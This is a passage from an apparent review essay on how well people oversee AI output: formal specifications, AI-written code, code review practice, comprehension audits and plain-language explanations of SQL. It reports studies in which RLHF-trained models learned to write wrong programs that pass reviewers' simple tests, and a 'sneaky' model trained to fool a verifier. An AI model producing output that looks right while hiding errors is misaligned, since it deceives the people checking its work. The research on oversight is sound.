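Some cases showed the raw formula. Others showed a text version, with English in place of the symbols, one condition per line and indentation for nested conditions. The rest showed a decision tree with a condition at each branch. Each specification contained 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were at most a paragraph long, much shorter than the rules of any real system.

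Participants scored an average of 13.6 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 10. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would average 15. Unlike that person, the participants caught some faulty specifications, but their overall accuracy was still lower.

Participants also tended to approve specifications. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the rules allowed. The scores aren't exact detection rates, because participants who answered "no plan can satisfy it" about a specification that allowed a loss got no credit, even though they had rejected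 it. Still, this tendency is a problem for oversight, because a reviewer's main job is to notice when a proposal allows something bad.

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was negligible in practice. The 13 people who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). An organisation that asked its experts to flag only the specifications they felt unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

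### Precise rules that people misread

The text version gives the experiment's best evidence on the role of notation because it replaced the symbols with English. Participants preferred it, and several said it was closer to natural language, but they did not score significantly higher with it. If unfamiliar symbols had been the main obstacle, the change should have helped a lot. A study of this size could have missed a small benefit.

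The flag example suggests why. "Between steps 0 and 10, the distance to the opponent is always more than 1" is easy to understand, but the reader still has to work out what could happen at step 12. The formula determines exactly which plans are allowed, so software can search through them, but a person has to imagine them, and there may be thousands. Siu made the same distinction to MIT News, saying that researchers confuse having precise semantics with being interpretable to people.

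The experiment doesn't show whether a written explanation would have worked better or worse, because its text version was a literal rendering of the formula. A real explanation might read, "The robot must keep clear of the opponent for the first ten steps, but not after that." Someone who read that would probably reject the specification. But an AI system that had overlooked the problem would leave it out, and might write only that the robot avoids the opponent and reaches the flag.

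The study is also an imperfect test of experts reading their own notation. Most engineers don't use temporal logic daily, and only 13 participants said they knew formal methods well. Even those 13 may rarely check by eye what a formula allows, since specialists usually write formulas or give them to software. An engineer approving a real robot might also take more care than the participants, who had little to lose from a wrong answer.

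Participants had no software to help them. A *model checker*, a program that searches all the possible behaviours of a system, could in principle have answered every question, because the conditions for winning are easy to formalise. The researchers chose a simple goal so that each question would have a definite right answer. In practice, people's judgement matters most for goals that nobody has managed to write down precisely, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. People seem unlikely to find those goals easier to check than a game with a few fixed rules.

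### How rarely researchers test claims of readability

Siu and colleagues also looked at whether researchers who call temporal logic interpretable had tested that claim. They found 25 relevant papers published between 2012 and 2022. Three cited social science research to support their claims, but none used that research in its method, and none had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications.

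A later survey from the same laboratory, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), covered explainable AI as a whole. It found 18,254 papers and identified 128 (0.7%) that had tested their explanations on people. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the researchers read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user interview" and would have missed studies that described their participants differently. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated its method with users, still a low share for a field whose purpose is to explain things to people.

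When researchers do consult people, they often ask for opinions instead of testing performance. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a system that learns symbolic safety rules for AI agents. On a five-point scale, ten practitioners rated its rules about 1.5 points higher for interpretability and more than two points higher for trust than the output of a language model doing the same job. Those ratings could help persuade a company to adopt the rules, but they may not mean that people can check the rules better, since participants in the robot experiment preferred one format without doing significantly better with it. If people trust the rules more without getting better at finding errors, the rules could increase overreliance.

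### Readers trained in the notation

Older studies tested people who had learned the notation they were reading. Rick Vinter and Martin Loomes studied how people reason about Z, a notation that describes software using logic and set theory. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, suggested that people make the same kinds of errors with formal descriptions that psychologists had found with ordinary language. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, reported that people's reasoning depended on details such as whether a statement was negative and how much real-world content it had. When a formula referred to familiar things, readers tended to rely on what they knew about those things instead of what followed from the formula.

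In their summary of this work, Siu and colleagues report that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. This offers some hope for the native-formalism claim, since engineers who have used a notation for decades may do much better than people who learned it in an afternoon.

Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) were more optimistic about Z. In their study, students on a course about specification and verification correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, 79% of those about logical implications and 63% of those about incomplete operations. Accuracy was highest for recognising symbols, which is the easiest part of a reviewer's job, and fell when the students had to reason about what the symbols implied.

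Linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL, has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" but no numbered time windows. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying it after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. One of the sentences described a red light that is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A researcher answered:

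```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

This means that at some point the light is on and from the next state onwards it stays off. A light that goes on, off, on and then off for good satisfies the formula, because the condition holds the second time the light is on. A correct version also has to keep the light off beforehand:

```
(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

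Four answers from researchers contained this kind of error. A larger team that included three of the same researchers, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later surveyed more students and the attendees of a specialist symposium. The two projects used different questions, so the groups aren't strictly comparable, but every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them:

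| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people from a specialist symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students who had only read a textbook | 48% | 66% |

This gives some support to having AI write the formulas and people read them. But the specialists still misread about one formula in five, and these formulas were much shorter than the rules for a robot. Translating a formula into English is also easier than judging it, since someone can translate the flag specification perfectly and still not notice that it allows a collision.

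People often misread a formula as stricter than it was. For example, `Red => after(after(after(Red)))` means that if the light is on now, it will be on three states from now. Four researchers read it as a rule that applies at every moment, although the formula has no "always". A reviewer who mentally adds a missing "always" will tend to approve specifications that are too weak, so such misreadings could explain part of the tendency to approve.

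Siu and colleagues found signs of that tendency when they reanalysed the 2022 answers to another task, in which people judged whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. People were right significantly more often than wrong in every condition except one, in which one of the three groups judged sequences that violated the formula. These participants did much better overall than those in the robot experiment. They already knew LTL, and they had to consider only one sequence at a time rather than every sequence the formula allowed.

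### Training people to explore what the rules allow

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the robot experiment, tested whether people would judge specifications better if they first tried out some of the behaviour the rules allowed. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications. The robot won if it reached its target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. A control group only read the specifications, while the other participants had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed it to reject it. For some of these participants, software checked that each path obeyed the specification.

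| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with software checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Each group had about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Overall accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 45% in the first experiment, but this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% instead of 33%.

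The tendency to approve didn't reappear. Participants were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones, even though these specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The evidence for that tendency is therefore weaker than the evidence that people judge specifications poorly. The tendency may depend on how researchers ask the question, how many specifications are faulty, or what kinds of faults they have.

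The paths people drew help explain why the exercise achieved so little. Without software to check them, 34% of the paths broke the specification, so many participants hadn't understood the rules. But understanding the rules wasn't enough, because people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. Three winning paths show only that the robot can win, and it takes just one losing path that obeys the rules to show that the specification is invalid. One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that "was trying to get tagged" and checking whether the rules would stop it. With the flag specification, this leads quickly to the unprotected steps after step 10. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

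Other projects try to teach the notation. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that writes exercises based on known mistakes and gives each learner more practice on their own weak points. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common misconception was again assuming an "always" that wasn't written. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer game in which players must read temporal formulas to cast spells. Neither paper compares its learners with people who trained another way, so we don't know how much better they became at catching bad specifications.

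### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may do better if software finds the revealing cases for them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a team that wrote STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations and used a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. From the examples, the team often discovered that a formula didn't mean what they had intended, even though they had backgrounds in logic. A tool like this could have drawn the path through (9, 0) for the flag specification, and hardly anyone who saw that path would have approved the specification.

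*Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), describes a method that goes further and hides the formulas altogether. A language model turns an English request into several candidate formulas. Software takes two of them and finds a sequence of states that satisfies one but not the other. The person then says whether that sequence should count. Given the two formulas for the red light, the software could show a light that goes on, off, on and then off for good. A person who wanted the light on exactly once would say no, which counts against the faulty formula. The process repeats until one candidate is left or the person has ruled them all out.

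The participants knew almost no LTL. They classified a median of 13 sequences when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven and 8 when there were three. These figures measure effort, not how often people reached the right formula. The method also depends on differences between the candidates. If every candidate for the flag specification let the rule about the opponent expire at step 10, the software might never show the person a collision at step 12. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which a person labels examples and answers questions in ordinary language, but leaves a study with human users to future work.

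## Human review of AI-written program code

Source code is a good test of whether a familiar notation helps experts oversee AI, because many programmers read other people's code every day, while few people in the temporal-logic experiments read formulas for a living. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, just over half of the participants reviewed code at least once a day.

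### How a code review works

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which contains the changed lines, a written description and often some tests. One or more colleagues inspect the change, comment on particular lines, and then accept it into the shared code, reject it or wait for a revised version (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

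Review tools show the change as a *diff*, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Here is an invented example from an online shop that offers free delivery on large orders:

```diff
 def delivery_fee(basket):
-    if basket.total >= 50:
+    if basket.total - basket.discount > 50:
         return 0
     return 4
```

Suppose an AI agent wrote this change with the description "Free delivery now depends on the price after discounts." It also wrote two tests, both of which the new code passes. The first expects free delivery for a basket with a total of 80 and a discount of 10, and the second expects a delivery charge of 4 for a basket with a total of 55 and a discount of 10.

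A careful reader can see a fault in the diff that the description and the tests don't reveal. The old code gave free delivery at exactly 50, but the new code requires more than 50, because `>=` has become `>`.

The new code may have another fault that the diff doesn't show. If `basket.total` already has the discount taken off, the new code subtracts it twice. A customer who pays 53 after a discount of 5 would have to pay for delivery, because 53 − 5 is only 48. To check, the reviewer has to open the file that calculates the total. The tests can't reveal the fault because they set the total by hand.

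### What reviewers find and miss

Code reviews do more than catch bugs. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird's 2013 study at Microsoft found that people gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but that the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which about 77% of the problems reviewers found, such as poor documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and 23% were faults in what the program did.

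Tufano and colleagues measured how many problems reviewers miss. They asked 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average, to review Java and Python programs averaging about 250 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. In one program, the conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

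In the 24 reviews done without AI help, the developers took 42 minutes on average and found a median of 50% of the planted problems. They could run the programs and the tests. They had never seen the code before, which made the task harder than reviewing a small change to a familiar program. But the researchers had chosen simple programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, so that nobody would need specialist knowledge.

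Code complexity and file order both affect how well reviewers catch errors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug if it was in a file they inspected early.

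AI has also made changes larger. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 47% said they encountered pull requests that were too large at least half the time. 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 13% said it happened less often. Asked about reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted, 47% said these had become more common and 19% said they had become rarer.

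Forty percent of respondents reported an increase in subtly incorrect code, while 26% reported a decrease. One developer described an "insidious" AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after accepting it. Such a change can pass its tests because they cover the problem the author had in mind.

### Adding AI review comments

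Tufano and colleagues also tested whether AI comments help. In another 24 reviews, the developers started from a review written by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time. In 24 more, they started from a list of every planted problem, meant to imitate the output of a much better tool. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers it was AI-generated.

| | No AI comments | ChatGPT's comments | Complete list |
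|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's comments mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average, yet developers who started from the comments found no more of these problems than those who worked alone. If they had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%. The missed problems may have been harder to find, but the comments also kept developers mostly on the lines ChatGPT had flagged, while those without comments looked more widely. Developers with AI comments wrote longer reviews, but the extra problems they reported were mostly minor.

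The AI comments didn't save time either. The increase in review time shown in the table isn't statistically significant, but even the developers with the complete list had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before looking at the AI's comments.

Reviewers may not want that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI review tool and generally preferred the one that gave them a review upfront to the one that answered questions on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. As in the temporal-logic experiment, people may not prefer what helps them find errors.

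OpenAI researchers got more encouraging results with a model trained specifically to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. They then compared reviews by other contractors with reviews by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained on such examples. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred the AI-written critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

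McAleese and colleagues also had people edit the critic's comments. These human-critic teams wrote more complete reviews than people alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic, so the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The people often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, much like Tufano's developers.

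The inserted bugs may have made people look worse at finding bugs than they are. Contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. People found ChatGPT's own bugs more easily, partly because the researchers only used ones that a person had already caught. Neither set shows how often people miss the mistakes an AI makes naturally.

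AI reviewers have improved since 2024, and most of those that Mahmud tested missed very few faulty Verilog modules. But some faults are hard to recognise from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which AI models reviewed five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge was needed to spot the bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs of one experiment, the AI reviewer raised a different issue and declared the function correct. The method was visible in the code, but recognising the bug required knowing which method the function should have used.

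Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions added more to the size and complexity of the code than the human ones did, which makes the next review harder. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers took account of 73.8% of an AI tool's comments. The two studies count different things, since a developer can take account of a comment without adopting suggested code.

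Extra AI-written code can slow reviewers down even when it is optional. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a company experiment in which an AI system drafted a fix for each review comment. Showing these drafts to reviewers increased the time they spent on each change by 5.5%, because they felt responsible for checking the drafts too. The team then hid the drafts from reviewers unless they clicked to see them, and the slowdown disappeared.

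### Adding an AI-written explanation

Researchers have tested AI review comments on code much more than AI-written explanations of it. Tufano and colleagues list nine earlier experiments on code review, which varied such things as the order of files and the tools for comparing versions. None compared code alone with code plus a prose explanation. A review comment points to a possible problem, while an explanation usually argues that the change is right. In the experiments on exam questions, such one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers.

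Reviewers do use AI explanations. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 79% of those who described how they used AI for reviewing said that it helped them understand the change or guided their review. Interviewees asked the AI for summaries, went through the code with it line by line, or asked it specific questions, especially when the change was large or the code unfamiliar. A reviewer can therefore ask about a particular case, such as what happens to a basket worth exactly 50, whereas a fixed description covers that case only if its author thought of it.

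Written descriptions also seem to have improved. In the same survey, 47% said descriptions now lacked necessary context less often than before, and 20% said more often. AI tools may be much of the reason, since they can write a full description in seconds. But 49% said authors were now unable to explain or justify a change more often, and 26% said less often. More respondents also reported spending more time on poorly explained changes than reported spending less.

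These answers are consistent if AI produces fuller descriptions of changes that nobody on the author's side understands. A detailed description used to suggest that the author had thought about the change. Now it may show only that the author used AI, so reviewers have less reason to trust the code because of it. One interviewee said that reviewers now need to scrutinize every pull request "as if an intern has written the code".

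Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. Respondents relied less on test coverage when AI had written the code.

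Experiments have produced mixed results on whether reviewers treat AI-written code more cautiously. Butler and colleagues cite an older experiment in which software engineers rejected changes more often when they were labelled as machine-written. They also cite a study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, though reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no such bias. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 students in which participants who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking. But Singh's experiment found no clear effect of telling developers whether a person or an AI had written a revision. In their own experiment, Butler and colleagues had each engineer review the same four pieces of code, with labels that varied at random. The label saying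 that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so they may have had little reason to distrust it. Some may also have missed the label, which appeared in the message describing the change.

The engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when a label said its author was a principal engineer rather than an entry-level one. The effect was small, but it shows that information presented with code can change how experts judge it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, and some engineers at first left no comments even on those. Butler and colleagues didn't report how many bugs the engineers found, so it isn't clear whether the senior label also made bugs easier to miss.

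### When training makes code harder to check

AI-written code can be hard to read even in a familiar notation. Companies commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that would get high ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more like them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with programs.

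The researchers first watched people check AI-written programs. People usually wrote and ran two or three simple tests. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they imitated this behaviour by rewarding a small language model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

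Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests on it, and earned more for correct judgements. The training increased the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely increased the share that were correct. On problems where both versions of the model gave a wrong program, the students accepted 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the extra mistakes didn't come from giving up sooner.

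The trained model's wrong programs had fewer *helper functions*, the small named pieces into which programmers divide a task, and more complicated branches and loops. In one example, the original model put the important calculation in a function called `check`, where students could easily find the error. The trained model wrote tangled nested loops instead. Students who couldn't follow the loops relied on their tests, all of which the program passed. On the full set of tests, it passed only 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

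This is strong evidence that writing in Python doesn't by itself make a program easy to oversee, but weaker evidence that models learn to hide errors from readers. The reward depended only on passing two tests, so readability didn't affect it. The code may have become messier only because nothing in the training discouraged it. The model was also small by today's standards, and ten students is a small group. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for being fully correct instead, the model's wrong programs misled people far less often.

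Developers could instead reward a model for being easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with solutions to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger model to play two roles. In its "helpful" role, the larger model had to write correct solutions that the small model would accept. In its "sneaky" role, it had to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model.

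As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions, so writing for a weaker machine reader also made the solutions clearer to people. However, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correct answers alone. People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Training for clarity therefore helps when the model's goal is a correct solution, but it can also make a wrong solution more convincing. The method may suit code better than prose, because developers can run extensive tests to see whether a readable program is also correct.

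### More code than people can read

Even readable code takes time to read. The developers in Tufano's study spent 42 minutes on programs of about 250 lines. At that pace, reviewers would need more than eight hours to check 3,000 lines, which an AI agent can write in far less time, and they might still miss half the problems.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted programming began, and 22% said it had become easier.

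AI reviewing hasn't solved this problem. Most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people with too many reviews turn to AI for help, so this doesn't show that AI makes the problem worse. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he "could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews".

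*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of public code in which many AI-written pull requests received no human review, and in which the people involved often steered the AI agent instead of checking its code independently. Zhong and colleagues found that when people did review AI-written code, they went through 11.8% more rounds of comments than for human-written code.

The proposal for comprehension audits includes figures from open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

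Each line of code gets less attention than before, though reviewers may be working just as hard. If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and reviewers write the same number of comments, the comments per line fall to 35% of the earlier level. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of people, so the match is only rough. About 80% of the changes without signs of AI use still got a formal review, roughly the same share as before, so counting approvals would hide most of the decline.

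### Auditing what people understand

The proposal is to test people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it without telling the contributors, then call the contributors to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would resemble an oral exam and might last 90 minutes. The contributors could use software to find and display their work, but they would have to explain it without an AI's help.

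The auditors would expect a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it, but only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers don't know. At least one person would have to be able to answer questions about each important point, but it could be a different person for each.

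Each audit would result in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the contributors had learned what they had been missing. The audits would cover only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance would take 90 audits.

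Nobody has yet tried this at a leading AI company. The sampling figures also assume that an audit always detects a lack of understanding, which is optimistic because contributors might study hard in the days before the meeting. Even an engineer who understands a change may not know whether it is correct. For example, they could explain the shop's new delivery rule perfectly without noticing that `>=` had become `>`.

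Still, the audits would address a problem that better notation can't. An AI system can write excellent code that nobody reads, and the usual record of approvals wouldn't show this. The proposal also allows people to learn how the system works from diagrams, experiments or an AI's explanations instead of the code, provided they can explain the work themselves. This makes sense if code is only one way to understand a program, but people who stop reading code may lose the ability to check those explanations. The proposal cites experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at reading code and finding bugs.

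### Explanations made of conditions to check

In *Abductive Vibe Coding*, Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) propose a different kind of explanation. They point out that a reviewer has a reason to accept an AI's prose explanation, because rejecting it may mean having to do the programming themselves. A formal proof avoids this problem but needs a formal specification, which many tasks don't have. As a middle ground, their method requires the AI to list conditions that, if all true, would make the program adequate.

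The method treats the AI as completely untrustworthy. The AI starts with the claim that the program does what the user asked, then breaks it into smaller claims until each one looks specific enough to check. Software tests whether the smaller claims imply the larger ones and confirms whatever it can from the code. Everything else goes on a checklist for the user.

Their example is a program that looks for signs of money laundering. A developer called Alice wants it to give each bank account a risk score, a decision ("flag", "review" or "ok") and a list of reasons. The decision should follow good practice in the field, and the reasons shouldn't accuse anyone or speculate. No one could easily turn those last two requirements into formal logic, but the AI can break them down:

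| Condition | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Every reason comes from a fixed list of seven sentences | Software |
| A higher score never leads to a milder decision | Software |
| None of the seven sentences accuses or speculates | Alice |
| The points for each risk, the thresholds and the maximum deduction follow good practice | Alice |
| The conditions about good practice are enough to establish it | Alice |

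Alice no longer has to search the program for every reason it might print. Software confirms that the list of reasons is complete, and she reads its seven sentences. She has more work to do on the condition about points and thresholds. In the sample program, a transaction with a high-risk country adds 6 points, mitigating circumstances can remove up to 4, and any account below 4 points is "ok". An account whose only warning sign is such a transaction can therefore drop from 6 points to 2, and nobody will look at it. The numbers are all in the code, but the checklist gives Alice a reason to ask whether they are right.

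The same approach would have helped with the shop's delivery fee. A condition such as "`basket.total` is the price before discounts" shows the reviewer which other file to open. But if the AI doesn't come up with that condition, the reviewer can only catch the omission by asking whether the stated conditions are enough, which may be the hardest check on the list.

The money-laundering example contains a small error. Alice asked for a whole-number score, but the AI's formal version of her request allows any real number, and the program rounds the score to two decimal places. Software could confirm that the score meets the formal version even when it breaks the original request. The checklist includes confirming that the formal version captures what Alice meant, so she has a chance to catch the error, but she would have to notice that the type of number changed. Murphy and colleagues haven't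 yet tested whether engineers do better with such a checklist than with the code alone or an ordinary explanation.

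## Queries, policies and specifications explained back in plain language

Programmers can at least read the AI-written code they review, but many other people have to approve work in a notation they can't read, even though they know best what they want. A business analyst may know little SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A compliance officer may know a railway's rules thoroughly without ever having seen them as logical formulas. These people need the proposal explained in plain language, and they can easily approve the wrong thing if the explanation is vague or mistaken.

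### Two meanings of an average

Suppose an analyst at a shop asks for the "average order value per customer". She wants each customer's average order, and then the average of those figures, so that every customer counts equally. An AI system writes this query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders;
```

It averages all the orders together, so customers who order often count for more. The query she wanted is longer:

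```sql
SELECT AVG(customer_average)
FROM (SELECT AVG(amount) AS customer_average
      FROM orders
      GROUP BY customer_id) AS customers;
```

The part in brackets groups the orders by customer and averages each group. The first line then averages the results.

If one customer placed three orders of 10 and another placed one order of 50, the AI's query returns 80/4 = 20, while the correct query returns (10 + 50)/2 = 30. The summary "Calculates the average value of customers' orders" fits both queries. The summary "Adds up all the orders and divides by the number of orders" fits only the AI's query, and an analyst who knows no SQL can see from it that the query ignores who placed each order. She could also work out the answer for these four orders by hand and notice that the query returns 20 instead of 30.

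But not every test table exposes the mistake:

| First customer's orders | Second customer's orders | Average of all orders | Average of customers' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 30 | 30 |

The gap between the two results equals the covariance between customers' order counts and their average order values, divided by the mean order count. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For the four orders above, the gap is −20/2 = −10. If every customer has the same number of orders, the covariance is zero and the results agree. Someone who makes up a simple test table could easily give each customer one order, which would hide the mistake.

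### How analysts check AI-written analyses

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check data analyses that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had written in Python. Participants saw a detailed description of the goal, the AI's prose explanation, its commented code, and tables of the original, intermediate and final data. Eight of the ten analyses were faulty, and each person checked between one and four analyses, for 52 checks in total. Thirteen of the 22 rated themselves as no more than "somewhat comfortable" with programming.

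In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by working out what the AI had done. When they noticed a possible problem, they often turned to the data to investigate it. They used the code about as often as the prose. One person who didn't know Python worked out how to do the task in SQL and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments.

One task contained a mistake much like the one about order values. The goal was to find the time of day with the lowest average fare to Chennai for each airline. The AI had looked for the single cheapest ticket instead, so one bargain could make an expensive time of day look cheap. One participant caught this by listing the necessary steps independently and then noticing that the AI's procedure had no averaging step.

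Another participant started from the AI's account and missed its error. The task was to count the different products customers had returned, but the AI had counted the units returned. The participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. Such a check can show that the AI did what it described, but not that it did what the analyst wanted.

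Participants often noticed errors sooner when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI said it had assumed that a column headed "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column held a yes-or-no flag, and two participants spotted the mistake. General knowledge also helped one person, who saw a problem in a list of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*.

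Gu and colleagues don't report a detection rate, but their counts give a rough lower bound on how many faulty analyses participants missed. In 18 of the 52 checks, the participant never noticed a possible problem. Only 13 checks involved correct analyses, so at least five faulty analyses apparently raised no suspicion. These participants had just seen a faulty example and knew that the AI might be wrong, so analysts at work may well miss more. Every participant had the prose, the code and the data, so the study can't show how much each helped.

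### Restating code as editable steps

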